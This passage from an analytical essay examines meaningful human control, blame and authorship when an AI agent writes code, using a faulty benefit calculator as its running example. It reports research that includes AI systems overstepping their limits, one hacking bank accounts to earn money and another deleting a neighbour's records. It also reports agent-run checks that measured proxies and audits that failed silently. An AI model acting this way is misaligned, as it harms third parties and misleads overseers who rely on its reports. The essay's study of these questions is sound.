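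No one person could do this for a very large system. But as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restate the condition, every action of the system must be traceable to the understanding of at least one person, who can be different for different actions. The policy lead could understand how income is averaged, while a security specialist understood how claimants' records are protected. This makes the condition easier to meet for large programs, although a fault that arises between two people's areas may still trace back to nobody.

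### Could have understood

The phrase "in the position to understand" leaves unclear how much anyone must actually have understood. The first statement of the condition offers the phrase as an alternative to understanding, and the later restatement uses only the phrase. The engineer could have read the calculator's code and compared it with the regulations but did not, so whether the engineer met requirement (a) depends on how one reads the phrase.

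On the looser reading, the opportunity to understand is enough. This is the more natural sense of the words, and it stops people from escaping responsibility by not looking. If tracing required actual understanding, an engineer who never opened the file could claim a responsibility gap, while a colleague who studied the code, understood it and let the fault through could not. It would be perverse to reward the first engineer for doing less, just as it would be to excuse the drunk driver for being unable to see the road.

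On the stricter reading, someone must actually have understood the system. Just after stating the condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system is under meaningful human control only if its actions trace back to "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person". They add that a legal duty is not enough if commanders don't feel that the weapon's actions are their own. Tracing should ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as someone to blame after one, and an engineer who could have read the code but didn't has not helped to prevent anything. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), which despite its title is a paper on AI-assisted research in ethics, follows this reading when it applies the tracing condition to writing. It asks whether the person who directed the AI understood the result and endorses it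 as their own.

The weapons case counts against a very loose reading of "in the position to understand". The commanders could presumably have asked the programmers what the weapon was unable to do. If being able to ask were enough, the commanders would have met both requirements and there would have been no gap. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do find a gap, and they attribute it to insufficient training or experience. To be in the position to understand a system, then, a person needs enough training, time and information that they would probably understand it if they did their job properly.

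An engineer who had two free days, the regulations and a policy lead nearby to consult was in that position. If the engineer instead had forty other pull requests waiting and no knowledge of benefit law, they were not in that position, and responsibility would trace back to someone else, as it can with the pilot.

The looser reading, limited in this way, seems right for blame, because someone who had a fair chance to understand and didn't take it has a poor excuse. But it is too weak a standard for releasing software. A calculator that nobody has understood can underpay claimants even if somebody could have understood it. Before release, the city should require that someone actually understands the choices that matter to claimants.

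Such understanding doesn't always come from reading code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform in use whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. Agents wrote the code, and other agents supervised and reviewed it. The operator found that the evidence about the system was unreliable. Some monitors measured a stand-in for the outcome that mattered, some audits failed silently, and the reported results did not show which checks were missing. This is only one case, but it suggests that someone who cannot read the code can still learn important things about how a system behaves, and that they must examine the checks as critically as the product. An operator who trusted every passing check would have been in much the same position as the commanders.

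### Whose reasons?

The tracking condition requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. They may belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) notes that what meaningful control amounts to depends on whose reasons the system must track. For setting an agent's limits in advance, the paper favours remote reasons, such as plans and values, over near ones, such as the intention to brake now.

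Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system should track normative reasons rather than motivating ones. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, such as a belief that it will rain together with a wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act, such as the coming rain. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Other writers on meaningful human control had mostly described the reasons as intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. But an addict acts on strong desires and lacks control because they fail to respond to the good reasons for stopping. In the housing case, a policy lead who misremembered the rule might have told the engineer to use twelve months. The calculator would then have done what the policy lead intended and still have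 failed the people it was for.

This creates a problem if tracking is also used to identify who is responsible. Some proponents had said that the people whose reasons a system tracks are the people in control of it. But on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, so a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else. An underpaid claimant's hardship would be a reason for the engineer, the policy lead and the vendor, so showing that the calculator responded to it would not single out any of them.

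Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. The first is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would mean rejecting some popular moral theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but the account would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility it was built on. The third, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to use tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

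This division of labour is sensible for software, because a tester can check whether the calculator follows the benefit rules without deciding whose rules they are. But it has an odd result when the commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon. The weapon does not respond to the normative reasons against the attack, so it would fail the tracking condition and would not be under meaningful human control, although she is clearly responsible for what it does. The division also makes the account rely more on the tracing condition, and therefore on the unclear phrase about being in the position to understand.

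### Four properties for designers

Engineers can't easily apply either condition as it stands, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that designers can work towards. They illustrate the properties with automated cars and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

The first is an explicit moral operational design domain, which states the situations in which the system can work and those in which it ought to. These can differ. A hammer, for example, can injure a person but ought only to drive nails. The statement has to cover conflicting interests, such as an employer's wish for more applicants and an applicant's wish to decide how to present themselves. The system must also stay within the domain.

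The second is that the people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the situation and one another's abilities. If a driver thinks the car is in charge while its software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is steering. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the program may each use a different definition of competence.

The third is that people have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager with the final say over whom to hire has authority, but loses the ability to use it well if they only sign off on the program's recommendations.

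The fourth is an explicit link between what the AI does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. People who make morally significant decisions should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and others should be able to readily identify the human decisions that led to any outcome.

According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and a system with all four may still not be. Each property is also a matter of degree, and the researchers offer no general rule for how much is enough. They admit that the fourth may demand more than the original tracing condition, which does not require anyone to keep records.

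The four properties were written for people and AI that work together while a system runs. The finished calculator contains no AI, so they fit the process of building it better than the product. That process did badly on all four. Nobody had said which claims the agent's code could safely decide. The policy lead and the agent assumed different periods for averaging income. The engineer had the authority to release the calculator but not the ability to judge whether it followed benefit law. The city could fix that only by training the engineer or sharing the authority with someone who knew the rules. The link back to human actions leads only to the approval and the incomplete instructions. Better record-keeping would not have extended it, because no person chose the twelve-month averaging period.

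### Measuring control in partly automated cars

Researchers have begun to study meaningful human control empirically, mostly in cars that steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with 103 users of a trial version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, 99 of them usable. They searched the transcripts for passages where a driver mentioned a task, such as braking, near a word about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons, meaning whether it had done what the driver expected.

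Across the four driving tasks, drivers mentioned feeling unsafe 37 times, and each time the car had failed to track their reasons. They mentioned feeling safe 54 times, and in 13 of those cases the car had also failed to track their reasons. Some drivers in those 13 cases felt safe because they could quickly take over, and others because they believed the car drove better than they did.

Part of this pattern is unsurprising, because the researchers took both the feeling and the car's behaviour from the same remarks. A driver who complains that the car brakes too late has usually described both. The 13 exceptions are more informative, because they show that people can feel safe with a system that isn't doing what they want. The study considered only the driver's reasons, not those of pedestrians and lawmakers, and did not test tracing.

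*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dividing the steering between a driver and an automated system, using 24 drivers in a simulator. Under shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and the driver could feel the automation's pull. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and it resumed steering when the driver stopped pushing. Each driver completed four trials in each mode, overtaking slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In every trial the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. After each trial the drivers rated statements based on the second, third and fourth properties, including statements about whether they had sufficient control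 and felt responsible.

Under shared control, drivers reacted faster and intervened more often, with lower peak force. They also seemed to feel more in control, though this comparison was exploratory. But their feelings were a poor guide to their driving. When the analysis adjusted for the mode and the other measures, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. The data supported only one of their 15 predictions linking a rating to a measure of driving: the more a driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, although the car was following a prerecorded path and understood nothing about the driver.

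Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even when the system might have limited their ability to act. The experiment can't confirm this, because every driver got the same instructions. The researchers treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method, because they tested only 24 people, all from a university's students and research community. They also point out that feeling in control doesn't prove that the conditions for control are met, and they did not measure the backward link.

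Reaction times have no obvious counterpart in code review, where an engineer can take a day over a change. The gap between feeling in control and being in control probably carries over better. An engineer's sincere report of feeling responsible for a pull request and in control of it would be some evidence for requirement (b) but very little for (a). An organisation can produce the feeling easily, with a job title or a box to tick, whereas understanding takes time and training. To measure understanding, researchers could plant a wrong rule in a pull request and ask reviewers to predict what the program would pay several claimants, including one who had just lost her job.

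## Blame that falls on the person nearest to the failure

An engineer who feels responsible for the calculator may also be the person everyone else blames for it. If the council asked who had underpaid claimants, the city could name the engineer within minutes, because the engineer's name is on the pull request. The city could then discipline the engineer and announce that it had dealt with the person responsible.

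*Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by design or by accident.

### Air France Flight 447

In June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it could not work without that measurement. The pilots then had to fly without the A330's usual protections, in which computers override any command that would take the plane outside safe limits.

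One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, and these two had enough height and time to do it. But neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning sounded again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

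French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, the signals the crew received, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up on this model. The company had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

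Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but points out that other people had created the conditions for them. The junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation, so they had little practice flying by hand. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, so only the crew was left to blame.

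Elish draws on a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so her evidence can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, where newspapers blamed the computer. The machine's overdoses came to light after months of inquiry, and the technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong. The fault in the calculator also took months to emerge, which might help the engineer. But unlike the technicians, the engineer could read the faulty line before anyone was harmed, and left a dated record of approving it.

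### Why a named person can hide the problem

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody meets the conditions for blame, whereas a moral crumple zone occurs when people blame the wrong person or only one of several people at fault. The two can occur together. If there were a responsibility gap in the housing case, the engineer would deserve none of the blame they received. If the engineer, the policy lead and their managers were each somewhat at fault, the engineer would deserve only part of it.

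A crumple zone, where blame falls on the person nearest to the failure, is harder to notice than a failure nobody is blamed for, because an inquiry that names someone looks finished. When an inquiry finds nobody to blame, people are dissatisfied and may keep asking questions.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the reverse of Elish's pattern, in which the AI model is blamed instead of the people and institutions behind it. The city could announce only that "the AI got it wrong," which would be kinder to the engineer but would still protect the same managers.

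### Green's argument against oversight rules

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules can make matters worse. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

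His first premise is that policymakers rely on this person to make a risky system acceptable. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

The second premise is that people cannot reliably do what these rules require. Green cites a general tendency to defer to machines, as well as police in London who judged computer-generated face matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do override risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants the tool recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's output doesn't solve the problem, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

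Green argues that the rules therefore reassure the public without making the system much safer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it still has the faults that worried the court.

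Green's last premise is that the rules move blame from the people who chose the system to those who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The software vendors blamed the operators, and the police chief said the investigation had failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the investigators, because they had decided to use the system.

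Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide without a human overseer.

The best argument for keeping oversight rules is that most of this evidence shows that people oversee algorithms badly, not that fewer people would be harmed without overseers. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also reports that people do better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. A defender could therefore keep the rules and add Green's demand for evidence. An overseer with real authority can also hear a claimant's objection and change the decision, which is valuable even if the overseer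 catches few errors unprompted.

The second premise is weaker for a benefit calculator than for a risk score. Nobody can know whether a particular defendant will reoffend, but a policy lead can work out from the regulations that a claimant should receive £650 and see that the program pays £312.50. The premise about blame applies to the calculator almost unchanged. Even an excellent reviewer will eventually miss something, and Green notes that relying on such a person would let leaders escape blame even if the oversight worked. The defender has to answer that blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. Poor work by the Detroit investigators would not make the chief any less responsible for choosing the system.

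### How people divide blame in experiments

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people assign blame by asking participants to judge fictional crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In the cases most relevant here, both drivers made a mistake, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in.

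In a study of 786 people, a human main driver received about 17 points more blame than a machine in the same role. In a second study, of 382 people, the difference was about 13 points. The researchers pooled ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility. A third study, of 586 people, found no such difference, but it used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed a human and a machine about equally.

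Higher blame for the human is not in itself unfair, since the human did make a mistake. A better test of Elish's idea is whether the presence of a human reduces the blame that goes to the machine, and it did. A machine that drove towards the pedestrian received an average rating of 68 when a second machine failed to intervene and 57 when a human failed to, although the first machine behaved identically in both stories. Where participants rated the car and its manufacturer separately, the researchers combined the two ratings, so the lower figure does not simply reflect blame moving from the car to the company.

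People sometimes blame the machine more than the person using it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 participants about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants' blame averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. The standardised effect (the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between participants) was 0.66, which is medium to large. In one version of a second study, with just over 50 people in each group, the user ordered the hacking, and blame averaged 87 for the user and 47 for the AI, an effect of 0.96. Who chose the harmful method seems to matter a great deal. That might help the engineer, since the agent chose the twelve months, but the agent misread a benefit rule, which is not a deliberate wrong like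 hacking a bank.

Blaming an AI system leaves open who should compensate the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to read two stories each and divide the fault as jurors would. In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that supplied the AI, and the AI. They then divided it again after being told that an AI system cannot bear legal fault.

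Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI some fault at least once. One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company, 45% to the user and nothing to the AI. The company's share fell from 40% to 30%. It would have risen to 55% if the company had taken over the AI's share. If everyone's share had grown in proportion, the victim would have had about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%.

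Fault moved to the victim or the user in 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, if the company is expected to absorb all of the AI's share. The figure is 27% of the 95 judgements for which the calculation was possible if the other parties' shares are instead expected to grow in proportion. The larger figure depends on assuming that the company should absorb the AI's share, which Nguyen and colleagues do not fully endorse. The smaller figure is better evidence of a shift towards the people nearest the harm, and it suggests that most participants did not shift fault that way.

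No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how observers blame a person who approved faulty AI-written code. The nearest evidence is about how programmers see themselves. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, reports a study of 30 participants by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. The more the AI contributed, the less participants felt the code was theirs, but they remained about as willing to be held accountable for it. Camargo notes that nobody has shown whether such attitudes last after an actual failure. The car and jury studies also leave out the employer, so they don't show how people would divide blame between the engineer and the city.

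### Matching responsibility to control

A fair arrangement would match a person's responsibility for preventing a failure to their authority to stop or change the work, their knowledge of what would count as a fault, and the tools and time they have to look for one. Lacking any one of these can make the others useless. For example, an engineer who can block the release of a benefits system but has never seen the benefit rules can't tell whether the system applies them correctly.

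*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly argues that the people public offices hold accountable should have discretion as well as something to fear from punishment. People in a moral crumple zone fear punishment but lack discretion. Jarmak likewise advises teams that run coding agents to assign responsibility only where control exists.

The principle limits blame more than it limits answerability or liability, both of which can exist without fault. Like the tracing condition, it does not excuse people who could easily have obtained what they lacked.

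Some proposals for AI-assisted review record who approved a change without ensuring that the person has control over it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a process in which AI agents help with the review and a person keeps the final authority to merge. This is meant to tie each AI output permanently to whoever authorised it, which helps an investigator find the approver. The paper also describes a developer who relies too heavily on a misleading security report and approves it. The approval would still be linked to the developer's name, but the paper acknowledges that responsibility for the resulting breach would be hard to determine.

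When someone is responsible for more than they can control, an organisation can give them more control. The city could have given the engineer the regulations, a few sample claimants whose correct payments the policy lead had worked out by hand, two days free of other work, and a promise that delaying the release would not count against them. This costs money but keeps a knowledgeable person close to the code. It fails when no realistic amount of support would be enough. According to Elish, Google's self-driving car programme decided it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a human in the hardest moments, and changed its approach.

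The alternative is to move the responsibility to whoever already has the control. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place it entirely on the people who configure an agent's operating limits. In the housing case, that could make the engineer, who wrote the agent's instructions, responsible again. A better candidate is whoever had one engineer with no training in benefit law both write the instructions and approve the result, because that person could have changed the arrangement with an email.

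Moving all the blame upwards would also be a mistake, because an engineer who isn't held responsible has less reason to check carefully. Dividing the duties makes more sense. Camargo lists several questions that a team should settle, including who can stop a release, who must question the evidence that the software works, and who investigates and repairs a failure. The city could make the policy lead responsible for whether payments follow the rules and the engineer for whether the code is sound. Their manager would be responsible for giving both time to check.

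### What the engineer accepted

One objection is that the engineer accepted this responsibility along with the job. Pilots, surgeons and engineers receive authority and pay partly because they agree to answer for what goes wrong, and nobody could run a hospital if every surgeon accepted blame only for what they fully controlled. Vendors reason similarly when their terms make the user responsible for checking an agent's output. Ordinary people seem to partly agree. Awad and colleagues found that participants gave some blame even to the passenger of a fully autonomous car, perhaps because the passenger had chosen to get in.

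The objection is partly right. Other people rely on an approval as a sign that someone has checked the work. If the engineer knew they couldn't judge the benefit rules and approved the calculator without saying so, they misled those people and deserve some blame. The policy lead might have looked at the sample payments if the engineer had written, "I have checked the code but not the rules."

Someone who accepts a role accepts blame for doing it badly, but only if a person could do it well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road, and she may have been looking away. Elish still questions whether anyone should have given her that job, since people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly from automation. The car's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency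 braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. She did not accept blame for either of these when she agreed to watch the road.

Suppose the city openly paid an engineer double to approve everything and take any blame that followed. The engineer could hardly complain of unfair treatment. But the claimants could still complain about the managers, who would have set up a process in which nobody compared the payments with the rules, whatever the contract said about who would lose their job.

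## Authorship: who counts as the author of what an agent wrote

A contract like that would determine who lost their job, but it would not make the engineer the author of the calculator in a way that helps an underpaid claimant, who wants somebody to explain the payment and correct it.

"Author" has four senses that matter here. It can mean whoever produced the text of a program or, in copyright law, whoever made the creative choices that the text expresses. Programmers also think of the author as the person who understands the program well enough to explain it and change it without breaking it. And in open-source projects, as in science, authors publicly vouch for a work by putting their names to it.

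A programmer who wrote the calculator by hand would probably have been its author in all four senses. There were always exceptions, such as code written by employees at work, which US law treats as authored by the employer. But people who wrote a program usually at least understood it. In Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?*, the programmer Marty Lamb remarks that nobody had to account for understanding separately, because it was so hard to write a program without it.

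### The text and the creative choices

The agent wrote the calculator's code, but the city's records may not show this. OpenAI's Codex made its commits (saved changes in a project's history) under the developer's login, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of them carried any mark of the agent. An investigator who trusted such a history would conclude that the engineer wrote all 2,300 lines.

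Copyright in the United States requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The case did not settle how much a person must contribute when they work with a machine. The Copyright Office's January 2025 report on copyrightability concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output to make them its author, because a prompt conveys ideas and the system determines how to express them. Rewriting the prompt many times doesn't change that. People can still claim whatever they wrote themselves, their own creative changes to the output, and their creative selection or arrangement of the material. Under earlier guidance from the Office, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux*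 (2026), applicants should claim only the human-authored portions of a mixed work.

By this standard, the engineer's instructions are probably protected by copyright, but most of the calculator has no author. The city therefore couldn't use copyright to stop a neighbouring city from copying it.

Linux's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. The licence depends on copyright, so LPAR argues that nobody will be able to enforce it once people can't tell which parts of the code a machine wrote. This goes too far for Linux, because people wrote decades' worth of its code and that code stays protected. The worry is reasonable for a new program that an agent wrote from prompts.

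Copyright is a poor guide to responsibility because it protects the way a program expresses a calculation and leaves anyone free to use the calculation itself. The choice of a twelve-month average cost claimants their rent money, but even a human programmer who made that choice would have held no copyright in it.

### Naur's theory of the program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the proper aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program deals with the problem at hand, and that the program's text is less important. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

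A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how its parts correspond to things in the world, what the program leaves out, and why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. Naur thought that no documents could fully convey these abilities, because recognising a resemblance isn't a matter of following written rules.

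One of his cases was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full source code with comments, extensive design notes, and advice from the first group. It still proposed additions that ignored what the existing structure could do and would have spoiled it. The first group saw the trouble immediately and suggested simple changes that fit the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without that help, a member of the first group learned that the original structure was still visible but shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

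Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought a new team could not revive it from documents alone, and would often do better to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch. This was a bold conclusion to draw from a couple of cases from his own experience. Organisations have maintained programs for decades after the builders left, though the work was often slow and expensive.

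The calculator's situation is worse than the one Naur described, because no person ever had a theory of it. The agent may have had one while it was working. The Linux kernel's developers seem to assume something similar. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* recommends fixing a bug in the same session that found it, because the model's reasoning context is still present and the fix will generally be better. If the agent did have a theory of the calculator, that theory disappeared when the session closed.

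Another agent can build a new theory of the program from the code, and current agents do this well enough to count against Naur's claim that a theory cannot be revived from the program's text. But the new theory would include the averaging over twelve months, and the agent would have no reason to think that was wrong unless it had also read the benefit regulations.

### What developers understand of code they made with AI

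Only a few controlled experiments bear on how well people understand what they build with AI, and they are small. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to complete short tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a Python library that was new to them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library's concepts and on reading and debugging code that used it. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

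Participants who handed the assistant the whole job tended to score below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked it only about concepts, tended to score 65% or more. This suggests that people can recover much of the understanding if they try. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions.

In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) had 18 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, the students finished faster and passed more tests, but they scored no differently on questions about the program. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect on understanding in either direction. Still, the result is some evidence against treating passing tests as a sign that the programmer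 understood the code.

The assistants in these experiments did far less on their own than current agents do. An engineer who delegates 2,300 lines to an agent skips more of the work that used to produce understanding, so the loss may well be larger. But neither team tested someone who had two free days to study finished code before approving it, which is what the city needed its engineer to do.

### Who comes back to repair it

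Programmers have also learned how systems work by repairing them, but in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, agents opened about 70% of the repairs to their own changes. The researchers followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents and compared them with 5,044 by people. They looked for later fixes to the same files within 30 days, and an AI model judged whether each fix repaired something the original change had introduced. One of the researchers rechecked a sample and confirmed 54 of the 60 repairs the model had identified in it.

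Over the period in which the two groups could be compared, 3.68% of pull requests by the agents of early 2025 needed a verified repair, compared with 2.34% of those by people. Within the same project, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The great majority of changes in both groups needed no repair that this method could detect.

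People contributed little to the repair pull requests that agents opened. On average, agents made 87.4% of the commits, and in 76.4% of these pull requests they made every commit. Both figures exclude Codex because its commits are unmarked. People opened 89.1% of the repairs to changes that people had made. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues interpret this as the old habit of owners fixing their own code, with agents as the new owners.

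The parallel is loose, because "a person" here means anyone on the project. The paper cites older research in which individual developers fixed only about half of their own defects, mostly because they felt responsible for the code. It also cites work on staff turnover in which experienced insiders took over departing colleagues' code. When an agent writes a change and then repairs it, the project is left with no such insider.

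By contrast, they also cite Sawada and colleagues, who tracked 508 agent-generated files and found that people wrote 83.2% of the commits to them. If that figure is sound, people are still getting to know much of the code agents write. But some of those commits may be agents' work under human names, as with Codex, and the commit history alone doesn't show how many.

### Signing for a patch

Anyone who submits a patch (a proposed change) to the Linux kernel vouches for it by ending it with the words "Signed-off-by" and their name. By signing, they certify a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin, which says that they created the patch at least in part, or obtained it from a proper source, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The certificate is about where the code came from, so a contributor could truthfully sign it for a patch that doesn't work.

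The Linux kernel documentation sets additional requirements for AI-generated code. Agents must not add the sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. Some contributors therefore declare that they helped to create code that may have no author under copyright law.

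Kernel contributors also had to disclose their use of AI with a tag, "Assisted-by". In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping it because many people left it out, it gave AI companies free advertising, and it wasn't clear what the information was for. Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied on the kernel's mailing list, pointing out that separate guidance on generated content still asked for disclosure. In October, senior maintainers agreed at their annual meeting to drop the tag.

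Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10%, carried the tag disclosing AI use, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used AI. Some contributors didn't disclose it because they feared a backlash, so reviewers could learn almost nothing from a missing tag. The maintainers still want to know how people made their patches, and suggested that contributors explain this in the message introducing a set of patches.

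Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wants contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. He sarcastically told critics that the project should ban compilers as well (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, 2026). The comparison is weak because, as Balić notes in *Outcome Liability* (2025), compilers are predictable, whereas agents plan under uncertainty. The agent chose the averaging period itself, but a compiler would have translated whatever period the engineer wrote.

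Torvalds's standard is still better than the tag, because reviewers care about understanding. It also works better for the kernel than it would for a city, because kernel maintainers can question a contributor and refuse the patch if the answers are poor. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, describes that ordeal as partly a test of whether people are serious. In the same post, he doubts that people who submit a lot of machine-generated code will be able to maintain it, or will care enough to stay and fix it. In the housing case, nobody questioned the engineer the way a kernel maintainer would question a contributor.

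Other projects have stricter rules. *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Gentoo (a version of Linux) and NetBSD (another operating system) moved to ban AI-generated submissions. Mitchell Hashimoto, who leads the terminal program Ghostty, argued in 2025 for compulsory disclosure, so that maintainers could decide how much attention a pull request needed. Like the kernel's tag, a ban depends on contributors' honesty, but it gives them a stronger reason to hide their use of AI.

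### Programmers who do not read the code

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making programs easy to read. On 23 July 2026 he said his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". Reading it would reduce the productivity he used them for. Instead he made the agents pass a long series of tests and quality checks, which he said gave him very high confidence in the result.

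In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026), a programmer who writes about software design, reports that Martin has since retreated from some of this, but Seemann takes the idea seriously. He first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then reflected that reading had never been foolproof either, because people miss defects in review and forget to write tests that matter. He argues that the process, like self-driving cars, only needs to do better than people did, and he sees no inherent barrier to that.

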